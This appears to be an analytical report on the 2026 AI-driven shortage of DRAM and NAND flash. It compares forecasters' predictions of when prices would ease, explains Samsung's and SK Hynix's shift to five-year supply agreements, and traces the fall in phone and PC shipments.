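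On 24 February, Gartner's *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle* (Masters, 2026) forecast that NAND flash would stay tight through 2027 and DRAM through 2030, and that new capacity would not materially rebalance supply before 2028. Gartner agreed with Ghazi about NAND flash but expected the DRAM shortage to last three years longer. A week later, Counterpoint's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27* (Hwang, 2026) gave 2028 as the likely turning point, when a new wave of production sites would begin to ramp up.

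By July, forecasters were revising their estimates of when in 2028 the shortage would ease. Wallace Kou, who runs Silicon Motion, which makes controller chips for flash storage, expected the shortage to worsen in 2027 and thought it might not begin to ease until the second half of 2028. He also expected prices to stay high for two to three years, according to Han (2026), in *Memory shortage to worsen in 2027 as AI inference strains supply*.

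Deloitte went further, writing in mid-2026 that the supply from makers' increased spending would not come online until 2029 or 2030. This makes more sense for plants that the makers have only recently decided to build. It is not true of all new supply, because the Cheongju fab is already open and the Idaho fab is due in 2027. Deloitte also thought that tight supply and high prices might last until 2029 or 2030 if the cloud providers keep buying.

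On 2 November Gerry Chen, the chief executive of Team Group, told investors that the worst of the shortage would last through the second quarter of 2027. He did not expect supply and demand to balance before the second half of 2028, according to Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*. Team Group is a Taiwanese company that buys memory chips and sells modules, so Chen sees the shortage as a customer. He said that suppliers were not delivering the full contracted volumes, and that the company had to buy the rest on the spot market at 30–50% above the contract price. But Team Group has also benefited greatly from the shortage, with its gross margin rising from 42.8% to 49.3% in one quarter.

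| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Ghazi, Synopsys | Shortage through 2026 and 2027 |
| Early February | Tan, Intel | No relief until 2028 |
| 24 February | Gartner | NAND flash tight through 2027, DRAM through 2030 |
| July | Kou, Silicon Motion | Worse in 2027; easing perhaps from the second half of 2028 |
| Mid-2026 | Deloitte | Tight supply possibly until 2029 or 2030 |
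| 2 November | Chen, Team Group | Balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest |

Anyone who starts from the makers' published construction schedules will arrive at 2028. The six forecasters' agreement on that year is therefore weaker evidence than six independent estimates of AI demand would be.

### The case for an earlier easing

In September, Sigmaintell, a consultancy in Beijing, expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 because DRAM capacity was expanding and demand was shifting, according to Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*. It also expected the memory market to keep growing through 2028 and possibly pull back in 2029.

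Sigmaintell's forecast and Ghazi's could both be right, because the gap could narrow all year and still be open in December. But Sigmaintell disagrees with the big makers. SK Hynix's chief executive called 2027 the worst year for supply (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*), and Samsung also expects 2027 to be worse than 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*).

Chinese expansion is the best argument for Sigmaintell's view. CXMT had 9.5% of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If its share of output is similar, doubling that output would add nearly a tenth to the world's DRAM supply, several times the shortfall TrendForce estimated for 2026. But a new fab takes many months to reach full output, and Wccftech's figure for doubled output combines CXMT with YMTC. IDC also warned that technology restrictions on Chinese producers make their contribution uncertain.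 DIGITIMES's *Ingenic says DRAM foundry capacity strain won't ease until 2H27* (2026) reported that Ingenic, a Beijing chip company, saw little chance of more contract manufacturing capacity for DRAM before the second half of 2027. That is later than Sigmaintell's forecast suggests, but earlier than most dates in the table.

In July, a rally in memory stocks stalled because investors feared that record spending on data centers could end in oversupply, Wang (2026) reports in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*. According to Herbst, Willy Shih of Harvard Business School does not expect volume production at new fabs before late 2027, and perhaps not until 2028. Shih has warned that every earlier memory boom ended when the new chips reached the market. The fabs that most forecasters expect to ease the shortage in 2028 could create a surplus if AI spending slows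 around the same time.

### What can be said before 2027

Ghazi did not distinguish between NAND flash and DRAM, but his forecast is more likely to fail for NAND. Khan (2026) wrote in *Korean, US And Japanese Suppliers Race To Upgrade Fabs* that suppliers were upgrading their fabs fast enough to ease the NAND shortage by late 2027, and TrendForce has since forecast falling contract prices from the first quarter.

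DRAM buyers are acting as though he is right. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reported that by August makers had finished much of their negotiation over who would get their 2027 capacity. In late October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that price growth had slowed sharply while shortages were getting worse. Its industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. They probably meant the supply left for smaller buyers after the cloud providers have taken their share, rather than the makers' total output, which Micron expects to grow.

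Ghazi would therefore be proved wrong only if buyers could get the DRAM they order, at normal lead times, well before December 2027. Slower price rises that year would not be enough. The big three have too little new capacity due by then to make normal supply likely. It would take a cut in AI spending or an unusually fast Chinese expansion, and construction times don't rule out either.

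## Samsung and SK Hynix: rising prices and tight supply into 2027

In early January 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix, which make about two-thirds of the world's DRAM, reportedly expected DRAM prices to rise every quarter through 2027. Contract prices have risen every quarter so far. In January the two companies also turned away customers who wanted contracts of two or three years, but by July both were signing five-year agreements.

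### The January press report

The evidence for the price forecast is second-hand. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK Reportedly Hike Server DRAM Prices 60-70%* (6 January 2026) summarized a report in the Korean business newspaper Hankyung that Samsung and SK Hynix had asked large customers, including Microsoft and Google, to pay 60–70% more for server DRAM in the first quarter than in the fourth. PC and phone makers faced similar increases. Both companies insisted on quarterly contracts because they expected prices to rise in steps through 2027. Buyers had little room to negotiate, and Hankyung described business hotels near Seoul full of purchasing teams from Amazon, Google, Apple and Dell.

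It isn't certain who made this forecast. TrendForce's summary attributes it to the two companies, but SemiMedia's *Samsung, SK Hynix shift DRAM sales from long-term to quarterly contracts* (2026), published two days later, attributes it to market participants in general.

If the companies did make the forecast, they still underestimated the first quarter. They asked for increases of 60–70%, but by February TrendForce expected server DRAM prices to rise 88–93%. Sellers usually ask for more than they expect to get, so even the companies seem not to have known how much buyers would pay.

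### What the companies said with their results

Nikkei Asia reported that executives at both companies expected shortages until 2027, but the remarks on record from 29 January, when both held their earnings calls, are more cautious. SK Hynix published its results on 28 January, a day before its call, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix posts record 2025 profit on AI memory boom* (2026). Samsung published its results on the day of its call.

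In its results release, Samsung (2026) mentioned limited supply and growing AI demand but gave no end date for the shortage. According to the summary in AlphaSense's *Samsung Electronics Co Ltd Earnings*, Samsung said on its earnings call that it expected a significant shortage to continue in HBM, conventional DRAM and NAND flash, again without giving an end date. Yang and Jin (2026) reported for Reuters that Samsung said the industry's expansion of production lines would remain limited in 2026 and 2027. Samsung also said that customers already hoped to secure volumes for "2027 and beyond", but The Korea Times' *Samsung reports solid recovery in 2025* (2026) places that remark in a discussion of HBM.

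SK Hynix did not forecast as far ahead as Samsung. It expected DRAM inventory to shrink further in the second half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Flags Ongoing DRAM Tightness in 2H26, NAND at Similar Levels* (2026). It also said that most customers were struggling to get enough memory, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2026). These remarks support "shortages until 2027" only if the phrase means until the start of that year. From Samsung's remarks about capacity, it is fair to infer that shortages would last until the end of 2027.

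Samsung gave an explicit date on 30 April, when its memory chief, Kim Jaejune, said that "significant shortages" would continue through at least 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix warn AI-driven memory shortages could last until 2027* (2026).

### Why refusing a long contract is a forecast

A seller who fixes today's price for two years gives up any increase during that time. Refusing such a contract makes sense if the seller expects the average price over those two years to be higher than the contract price.

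Suppose a chip cost $100 in late 2025 and a maker can now charge $160, the low end of what the Korean companies were asking. A customer offers to buy one chip per quarter for eight quarters at a fixed $160, or $1,280 in total. The maker compares that with what it expects to earn by renegotiating every quarter:

| Expected path | Price in each of the eight quarters | Total | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
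| Steady rise | $160, 170, 180, 190, 200, 210, 220, 230 | $1,560 | Refuse |
| Sharp rise, then a fall | $160, 200, 240, 240, 200, 160, 120, 100 | $1,420 | Refuse |
| Brief rise, then a glut | $160, 180, 160, 130, 110, 90, 80, 80 | $990 | Sign |

A maker that expects the steady rise would sign only at a fixed price of $195 or more. But the maker in the middle row also refuses, even though it expects the price to end up back at $100. The refusals in January therefore show that the companies expected higher prices on average, but not that they expected a tight market at the end of 2027.

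Refusing the fixed contract was very profitable. By TrendForce's figures, which include a forecast for the fourth quarter, the same chip sells for an average of about $320 in 2026. Selling one chip each quarter that year would bring in about $1,280, as much as the fixed contract would have paid over eight quarters.

For a while the companies shortened their contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix shorten memory contracts* described a move to "post-settlement" pricing, which lets the maker adjust the price after delivering the chips. Some contracts ran for only a month, and even Apple had locked in its prices only for the first half of 2026, according to Korean reports cited by TrendForce.

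### The switch to five-year agreements

The first signs of a move toward longer contracts came while contracts were still getting shorter. In February, SK Hynix told investors on a Goldman Sachs call that it could not fully supply any customer and that the industry had begun negotiating long-term contracts, according to Wallstreetcn's *SK Hynix Goldman Sachs conference call* (2026). On 18 March, Samsung's co-chief executive, Jun Young-hyun, told shareholders that the company was considering contracts of three to five years, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giant Shifts Strategy* (2026).

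By April Samsung had reportedly decided that all new contracts would run for at least three years. SK Hynix was negotiating a five-year deal with Google for conventional DRAM and a three-year deal with Microsoft for DDR5, according to Korean reports collected in TrendForce's *From Annual Deals to 3–5 Year LTAs* (2026). In late July SK Hynix said its standard term was five years, according to the Korean business daily Money Today (2026).

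On 30 July Samsung said it had signed agreements with its five largest data center customers and was close to signing five more. Together, these agreements would cover 60–70% of its DRAM and NAND flash capacity, according to *삼성전자 "글로벌 5대 고객과 LTA…메모리 60~70% 장기계약"* (권, 2026). According to Wallstreetcn's transcript of the call, the agreements start at five years and the two sides can extend them by a year each year, so a customer that keeps renewing always has about five years of supply under contract.

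The 60–70% is Samsung's target for the share of its 2030 capacity under contract, not the share of its current output already under contract. Samsung specified the year in October, as 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중"*. By then it had signed ten long-term supply agreements and was negotiating ten more, and phone and car makers had started asking for them too.

Over the same months, both companies began forecasting a longer shortage. Kim argued in July that a new fab takes more than three years to reach production, so supply could not grow much before 2028. He expected unmet demand from 2026 to carry over and make 2027 worse. Reports differ by up to a year on when he thought the shortage would end. *Samsung Sees Chip Shortage Extending To 2028, Touts Long-Term Supply Deals* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that it would extend "into 2028", while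 Chen reports that it would last through 2028.

Samsung said in October that supply would still be tight in 2028, but it based this on the combined views of market research firms, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. Samsung's statement should therefore not count as an independent forecast.

In July, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said 2027 would be the worst year ever for supply. Roach reported that Kwak expected the shortage to last until 2030, but TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026) reports that he expected demand to exceed supply even after 2030. Chey Tae-won, who chairs the parent company, SK Group, had already said in March that a wafer shortage could last until 2030. Kwak had an extra reason to stress demand, because SK Hynix was listing its shares on Nasdaq at the time and raising about $26.5 billion, largely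 for new factories.

| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January (reported) | Samsung and SK Hynix | DRAM prices rise each quarter through 2027 |
| 29 January | Samsung | Industry expansion limited in 2026 and 2027 |
| 29 January | SK Hynix | DRAM inventory shrinks further in the second half of 2026 |
| March | Chey, SK Group | Wafer shortage possibly until 2030 |
| 30 April | Kim, Samsung | Significant shortages through at least 2027 |
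| July | Kwak, SK Hynix | 2027 the worst year; shortage until 2030 or beyond |
| 30 July | Kim, Samsung | 2027 worse than 2026; shortage into 2028 |
| 29 October | Samsung | Supply still tight in 2028 |

### What each side gains

Customers get a promised supply, which they now care about as much as price, according to an industry official quoted in The Star's *AI rewrites the rules of memory chip sales* (2026). The makers get predictable sales and money to build with. In SK Hynix's talks, the reported upfront payment was 10–30% of the contract's value, or $1–3 billion on a $10 billion contract. Samsung had collected about a quarter of its agreed prepayments by the end of July.

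These payments also make it expensive for a customer to walk away. Han Dong-hee, an analyst at SK Securities, called the arrangement "mutual hostage-taking".

Samsung uses the agreements to decide how much capacity to add. It builds cleanrooms first and installs equipment only once customers have signed for the output, according to *Samsung earnings call*, an investor's newsletter by aaig. That lowers the risk of a glut, but it also means customers without an agreement are supplied last. Collapsing memory prices made electronics cheaper in past downturns, but analysts cited by TrendForce in March thought long contracts could weaken that benefit to consumers.

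### How the price limits work

A long-term agreement can set a floor, a ceiling or both. Between the two limits, the customer pays the market price. Take an agreement with a floor of $200 and a ceiling of $400:

| Market price | Customer pays | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $400 | Customer saves $100 |
| $300 | $300 | None |
| $120 | $200 | Maker gets $80 extra |

The floor would be useless if the customer could stop buying under the agreement and pay $120 elsewhere, so some agreements add a take-or-pay clause, like those in Micron's contracts. Samsung said it had set floors for its standard products high enough to cover the risk on its investment, but it has not disclosed their level.

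Agreed prices have already hurt SK Hynix. Counterpoint Research estimated that the company's share of DRAM revenue in the second quarter was 26%, only one percentage point ahead of Micron's, partly because earlier long-term HBM agreements had limited its gains from the rally. Its large share of HBM would have limited those gains even without the agreements.

By the end of 2026, the price limits were affecting the whole market. TrendForce found in its fourth-quarter outlook that price bands were keeping some sellers' server DRAM increases below the market average (蘇, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, 2026). On 1 December, it said conventional DRAM contract prices would rise only 10–15% in the quarter because ceilings applied to nearly half of the volume purchased and because PC and phone makers could not afford to pay much more (Yicai, *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%*, 2026).

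As with Micron's contracts, buyers without an agreement can therefore face much larger increases than the average. If prices for half the volume did not rise, prices for the other half would have to rise about 25% to produce an average increase of 12.5%, assuming both halves started at the same price. The actual figure is probably lower, because prices under some agreements will have been below their ceilings and could still rise.

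The agreements had also pushed prices up in the third quarter, through the extra orders that cloud providers placed after signing them.

### Why the makers changed course

One explanation is that Samsung and SK Hynix became less sure that prices would keep rising. After the April reports, Saleem, in *Peak DRAM Prices In Sight*, asked why the companies would lock in prices if they expected much higher ones later. Some evidence supports this explanation. In March the Korean newspaper Chosun Daily reported that Samsung was assessing the risk of a market reversal as early as 2028. A company also has little reason to bargain for a price floor unless it thinks prices might fall to that level.

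But the makers could have switched without changing their forecast, because the price on offer had changed. A maker that always expected an average of $250 over the life of a contract would refuse $160 in January and accept the second-quarter price of about $314. Under the new agreements, the maker also keeps any price increase up to the ceiling, or the whole increase if there is no ceiling. The agreements run to about 2031, so a company can sign one while expecting high prices through 2027 and a slump afterward. Saleem also called the "peak" too early, since TrendForce's figures imply a further rise of about 30% between the second and fourth quarters.

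Samsung's explanation was that swings in consumer demand had repeatedly put the memory business through booms and busts, and that it wanted steadier, more predictable sales. There is also a financial motive. Digital Today (2026) described SK Hynix's new contracts as an attempt to change how the market values memory companies, whose shares have usually been cheap because their profits can collapse. Investors were worried about this in July, when Samsung's shares slipped and SK Hynix's fell 5.6% on the day Samsung reported a 70% operating margin in chips. An analyst at Mirae Asset Securities said people doubted that such margins could last.

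Samsung was receiving requests for multiyear contracts in January. By July nearly every customer wanted one, and Samsung could not supply them all. AI developers had also begun approaching it directly instead of relying on cloud providers. In October, Samsung received many more requests to extend existing agreements than it had expected.

This demand can't explain the switch by itself, because customers had asked for long contracts in January and been refused. They seem to have changed what they offered in return. Reports of the January refusals don't mention prepayments, purchase commitments or price floors, all of which were part of the talks or the signed agreements by July. Micron had also signed its first five-year agreement by March, which gave its Korean rivals a reason to act before their best customers committed elsewhere.

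The wish for security, on terms that had become very good for the seller, best explains the timing. Doubts about prices after 2027 fit this explanation, because a price floor would be most valuable then. There is much less sign of doubt about prices in 2027. By late October Samsung had sold all the HBM it would make that year, at its target prices, and customers were asking for more.

Samsung plans to invest 76.8 trillion won in its chip division in 2026, 62% more than in 2025. Yet that is only a little over half of its memory business's revenue in the third quarter alone. As at Micron, construction limits and deliberate restraint could both explain why Samsung isn't investing more.

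### The price forecast so far

The January forecast that DRAM prices would rise has held in all four quarters of 2026, if TrendForce is right about the fourth. The increases have shrunk from 93–98% to 10–15%, but the forecast did not specify their size. The forecast would be wrong if DRAM contract prices fell in any quarter before the end of 2027.

TrendForce found that PC makers kept buying DRAM in the fourth quarter, even as high memory prices threatened their sales, because they expected supply to stay tight in 2027. Some of that DRAM may be what they would otherwise have bought next year, which would make a pause in price rises more likely.

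## DIGITIMES, Counterpoint and IDC: market size, device sales and when prices would level off

In January 2026 three research firms made milder forecasts than TrendForce or forecast different things. DIGITIMES expected memory revenue of about $300 billion for the year, less than a third of what now looks likely. Counterpoint Research expected price rises to slow sharply after March, and it had forecast only a small fall in phone sales. IDC's Jitesh Ubrani said that prices might stop rising but would not fall substantially before late 2027. Only Ubrani's forecast can still prove right, and prices are still rising.

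### DIGITIMES: a $300 billion market

DIGITIMES forecast on 7 January, in *Global top-3 memory maker status, 4Q 2025* (2026), that revenue would grow by more than 40% because HBM and general-purpose memory would both stay scarce. It also expected competition in HBM to push the makers toward other products, such as GDDR7, the newest memory for graphics cards.

DIGITIMES was right to forecast growth, but its figure was low even given what was known in early January. DRAM makers had taken in $53.58 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Four quarters at that rate, plus a repeat of 2025's NAND flash revenue, would come to about $284 billion by TrendForce's count. DIGITIMES seems to count less revenue than TrendForce, since it put 2025 at a little over $200 billion rather than $235 billion. After adjusting for that difference, its forecast was only about 16–24% above the late-2025 rate. TrendForce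 was already forecasting that conventional DRAM prices would rise 55–60% in the first quarter alone.

Five days earlier, DIGITIMES had also said that tight supply would push prices higher throughout 2026. It may have calculated its revenue forecast before the late-2025 price jump appeared in memory makers' results.

DRAM revenue alone passed $300 billion in the third quarter. On 25 November TrendForce forecast 2027 revenue of $1,153 billion for DRAM, up 69%, and $419.3 billion for NAND flash, up 29%, according to 凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Those growth rates imply about $682 billion and $325 billion for 2026, or roughly $1 trillion together. DIGITIMES's forecast was therefore too low by a factor of more than three. At the end of 2025, TechInsights had also underestimated growth, expecting only 66%.

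### Counterpoint: a slowdown after March

In December 2025 Counterpoint expected memory prices to rise 30% through the fourth quarter and possibly another 20% in early 2026, according to Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis*. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Tracker January 2026* raised both figures to 40–50% and forecast a rise of about 20% in the second quarter.

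Under Counterpoint's January forecast, memory that cost $100 in late 2025 would have cost about $174 by the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce's figures for conventional DRAM give about $314. The two are not strictly comparable, because Counterpoint's forecast covered memory in general, but the difference in products can't explain a gap that large.

Counterpoint expected the price of a 64-gigabyte server module, which had jumped from $255 to $450 in the fourth quarter, to reach $700 by March. It added that $1,000 "would not be surprising" at some point in 2026. The module passed $900 by early February. Hwang (2026), in *Memory Price Tracker Feb 2026*, reported that suppliers were putting off contract talks until after the Lunar New Year, when they expected higher prices. After the holiday such modules were up 150% on the previous quarter, according to PC Gamer's *'There is no scenario where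 memory prices correct in the second half'*. From a base of $450, that is $1,125, so the price passed $1,000 within about two months.

Counterpoint expected DRAM production to grow 24% in 2026, well above IDC's 16%, so its forecast did not depend on weak supply growth. It misjudged how much buyers would pay.

### The case for a fall in 2026

Past memory booms are a good reason to expect high prices to end in a glut. When prices rise, every maker earns enough to build new capacity, and none wants to lose market share to a rival that builds first. Fabs take two years or more to build, so nobody sees the combined effect of these decisions until the new chips arrive at about the same time. Leaving a finished fab idle costs so much that its owner keeps it running as prices fall.

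One memory executive told Reuters that companies were wary of overbuilding because new plants could sit idle if the surge in demand passed. DRAM suppliers' stock fell from 13–17 weeks in late 2024 to 2–4 weeks by October 2025.

Sascha Krohn, Asus's director of technical marketing, said the most optimistic forecasts he had heard were for prices to fall by the middle or end of 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Asus says memory shortage should start to normalize by 2027*. He did not say whose forecasts they were. His own guess was that prices would start to normalize in 2027. Ubrani said the industry had once expected prices to stabilize in 2026.

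New fabs could not have caused a fall that soon, so it would have had to come from weaker demand, and there was a decent argument that it might. Device makers were buying early to get ahead of price rises, so their orders could drop once their warehouses were full. Expensive memory would also raise the prices of phones and PCs and reduce their sales. And if buyers had placed duplicate orders with several memory makers, they could cancel the extras as soon as supply improved.

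In December 2025, IDC distinguished this boom from earlier ones, describing a "potentially permanent" shift of wafer capacity from consumer devices to AI data centers. If data centers bought all the memory that phone and PC makers stopped buying, falling device sales would not leave memory makers with unsold chips.

IDC was right about DRAM in 2026. Phone and PC sales fell much further than almost anyone had forecast in January, and DRAM contract prices still rose every quarter. It is still unclear whether the shift is permanent. Khe-hyun Kyung, who used to run Samsung's chip division, argued in the spring that Chinese investment in DRAM would start to bring prices down in the second half of 2027 or early 2028, according to Notebookcheck's *Ex-Samsung exec says Chinese DRAM could end shortage*. A fall then would fit the industry's usual cycle, though the boom would have lasted longer than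 the optimists expected.

### IDC: no substantial fall before late 2027

Ubrani presented his forecast to The Register as the industry's latest consensus, according to the summary that NewMaxx reposted. He didn't say when prices would stop rising, so slower increases in 2026 neither confirm nor refute his forecast.

That month he also said that shortages would outlast 2026 and hurt cost-conscious buyers most, according to *The RAM shortage’s silver lining*.

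IDC then pushed its dates back. In February, Popal and Jeronimo (2026) expected memory prices to stabilize by mid-2027 without returning to their previous level. In March, Ubrani expected prices to ease somewhat from 2028 (Ubrani and Reith, 2026, *IDC Cuts 2026 PC Outlook to -11.3%*). By June, IDC (2026) expected no relief from the shortage before the end of 2027 and further price rises. On 2 December, IDC forecast relief in the second half of 2028, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026).

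These revisions are all consistent with Ubrani's January statement, because "not before late 2027" gives only an earliest date. But if the statement is read as a forecast that prices would fall in late 2027, it now looks too optimistic.

### Phone and PC sales

IDC estimated in December 2025 that memory makes up 15–20% of the cost of parts in a mid-range phone and 10–15% in an expensive one. If a mid-range phone contains $200 of parts, including $35 of memory, a tripling of memory prices would raise the cost of parts to $270, or by 35%. The maker can raise the phone's price, accept a lower profit, put in less memory or stop selling the phone. In February, IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) gave the example of a phone that would once have had 12 GB of working memory and 256 GB of storage, but might now launch at the same price with 8 GB and 128 GB.

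Cheap phones earn their makers the least profit with which to absorb higher memory prices. More than 360 million phones sold for under $150 in 2025, and IDC expected many makers to abandon that price range.

Counterpoint had forecast in December 2025 that phone shipments would fall 2.1% in 2026, The Star reported. IDC kept its official forecasts that month but published two scenarios for a worse market. By late February, its outlook was worse than the pessimistic scenario. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) lowered IDC's forecast again.

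| Date of forecast | Phone shipments in 2026 | Average phone price in 2026 | PC shipments in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, Counterpoint | −2.1% | not given | not given | The Star |
| 18 December 2025, IDC's moderate scenario | −2.9% | +3–5% | −4.9% | IDC |
| 18 December 2025, IDC's pessimistic scenario | −5.2% | +6–8% | −8.9% | IDC |
| 26 February 2026, IDC | −12.9% | +14% | −11.3% | IDC; Popal and Jeronimo |
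| 26 August 2026, IDC | −16.7% | +27.6% | not given | Popal and colleagues |
| 2 December 2026, IDC | −14.0% | +28.7% | −13.9% | Gangwar |

The last row is still an estimate, but it should be close because eleven months of the year have passed. IDC expects makers to ship 1.09 billion phones and 255 million PCs in 2026, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). The fall in phone shipments is nearly seven times what Counterpoint forecast and almost three times the fall in IDC's pessimistic scenario. The rise in the average phone price is more than three times the rise in that scenario.

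Phone shipments fell most sharply in the second half of the year. *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low* (Rojas, 2026) reports Counterpoint's estimate that third-quarter shipments fell 20% from a year earlier, to the lowest third-quarter level since 2012. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) put the fall at 22%.

IDC did better at predicting which phone makers would suffer. In December 2025 it expected makers of cheap Android phones to cope worst and Apple and Samsung to cope best, because those two could secure memory 12 to 24 months ahead. Apple and Samsung were the only brands to gain market share in the third quarter. IDC now estimates that Android shipments will fall 21.4% for the full year.

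IDC has raised its 2026 phone forecast by about 34 million phones since August. In the same revision it cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million, so it has mostly moved the expected losses later. It expects phone shipments to fall another 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million, and PC shipments to fall 11.2%. Counterpoint expects phone shipments to fall by only 6%.

### What a 29% higher average price means

The average phone price also rises when cheap phones disappear, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026), so a 28.7% rise in the average does not mean that the same phone costs 28.7% more.

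IDC's figures for 2025 and 2027 allow a rough estimate of how much the loss of cheap phones raises the average price. In 2025 the average phone cost about $455, and 533 million of the 1.27 billion phones shipped cost less than $200. If those cheap phones averaged $150, the others averaged about $676. IDC expects only about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027. Even if neither group's average price changed, the overall average would rise 27%, to about $577. IDC forecasts $682, so the loss of cheap phones could account for about half of the two-year increase.

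That share is probably too high, because a phone whose price rises from $190 to $210 leaves the cheap group but still costs far less than $676. But the remaining increase, about 18%, fits IDC's expectation that every major brand will raise prices by 10–30%.

### Why slower price rises did not end the shortage

Weak device sales began to slow the rise in memory prices in the third quarter. TrendForce forecast that DRAM contract prices would rise much less that quarter than in the second. In July it attributed the slowdown to phone and PC makers reaching the limit of what they could afford, but it still described the DRAM market as "extremely tight."

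Suppose memory makers can supply 100 units of DRAM, but cloud providers want 60 and device makers want 50, leaving the market 10 units short. Device makers then find memory too expensive and cut their orders to 40, which alone would end the shortage. If cloud providers raise their orders to 70 at the same time, the market is still 10 units short. Prices may nevertheless rise more slowly than before, because device makers refuse to pay much more and cloud providers have long-term agreements that limit their price increases.

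Something like this happened in 2026, as memory makers kept moving capacity from PC and graphics memory to other products, mainly server memory. Phone makers ordered more cautiously, but phone memory stayed scarce because suppliers prioritized AI.

The shortage of NAND flash was less severe. By July, flash storage for phones was easier to get, and demand from makers of USB drives and memory cards was so weak that TrendForce expected much smaller price rises for unpackaged flash. Suppliers were also shifting NAND capacity to data center drives, but this did not use up all the spare supply.

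In October Han reported that DRAM makers were still restricting shipments even though price growth had slowed. The industry sources who predicted a 30–50% cut in supply thought the cut would widen the gap in 2027.

Smaller buyers are the most exposed to the shortage because long-term agreements reserve output for other customers. A month earlier, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) had reported that the growing number of agreements would make the imbalance worse. Suppose module makers get 10 of every 100 units produced. If output grows to 120 units the next year but customers with agreements take 117, module makers get only 3, a 70% drop, even though total output has grown by 20%.

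C.K. Chang, chief executive of the Taiwanese module maker Apacer, warned in July of a cut of about that size. He said module makers might get only 30% as much DRAM from the major makers in 2027 as in 2026, though he expected prices to rise more slowly, according to Tom's Hardware's *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%*. Apacer had stockpiled $383 million of memory, so it stood to gain if its customers believed him. Still, his warning fits what DIGITIMES heard from others.

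### What forecasters expect in 2027

On 18 November, TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would keep rising throughout 2027, but by less and less, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The table applies the midpoint of each range to the chip that cost $100 in late 2025.

| Quarter | Forecast rise on the previous quarter | Price of the chip |
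|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–15% | $408 |
| First quarter of 2027 | 5–10% | $439 |
| Second quarter of 2027 | 3–8% | $463 |
| Third quarter of 2027 | 0–5% | $474 |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | 0–5% | $486 |

The chip's price would rise about 19% during 2027. Its average price for the year would be about $465, 45% above the 2026 average of $320, because the chip was much cheaper in early 2026. A company that budgets by the year would therefore face another large increase even though the quarterly rises had nearly stopped.

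Counterpoint expects smaller price increases through the first quarter of 2027 and stable prices around the middle of the year. Its forecast differs only slightly from TrendForce's, and the difference shrank within a week, when TrendForce said on 25 November that DRAM prices might be flat in the second half of 2027.

TrendForce also cut its revenue forecasts for 2027 that day. According to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*, Chinese cloud providers had begun to reduce their 2027 orders, partly because they could not get enough GPUs and already held a lot of stock. North American providers quickly took the server DRAM that the Chinese companies gave up, but they did not order enough extra data center drives to make up for the Chinese cuts in NAND flash.

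NAND flash now looks much more like a normal memory cycle than DRAM does. TrendForce expects makers to raise their NAND investment by 26.7% in 2027 and total output by 25–30%. Some of the extra output will come from chips with more layers and cells that store four bits each, rather than from new buildings. TrendForce expects NAND contract prices to fall 0–5% in the first quarter and declines to spread to all products from the second.

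TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices to start falling across all products in the first quarter of 2028 if growth in server shipments slows while supply keeps increasing, as すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) reported. In mid-2026, the brokerage Bernstein had similarly forecast that SK Hynix's DRAM prices would peak at the end of 2027 and decline in 2028, according to PC Gamer's *Analysts think SK hynix's DRAM and NAND prices will finally drop*.

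| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Prices stop rising | Prices fall or supply eases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubrani, IDC | January | Possible halt, no date | No substantial price fall before late 2027 |
| Popal and Jeronimo, IDC | February | By mid-2027 | No return to the previous level |
| Ubrani, IDC | March | Not given | Some easing of prices from 2028 |
| Kyung, formerly of Samsung | Spring | Not given | Prices fall from the second half of 2027 or early 2028 |
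| Bernstein, for SK Hynix | Mid-2026 | End of 2027 | Prices fall in 2028 |
| Counterpoint | November | Around mid-2027 | Not given |
| TrendForce, DRAM | November | Possibly the second half of 2027 | Prices fall from the first quarter of 2028 |
| TrendForce, NAND flash | November | By the first quarter of 2027 | Prices fall from the first quarter of 2027 |
| IDC | December | Not given | Supply eases in the second half of 2028 |

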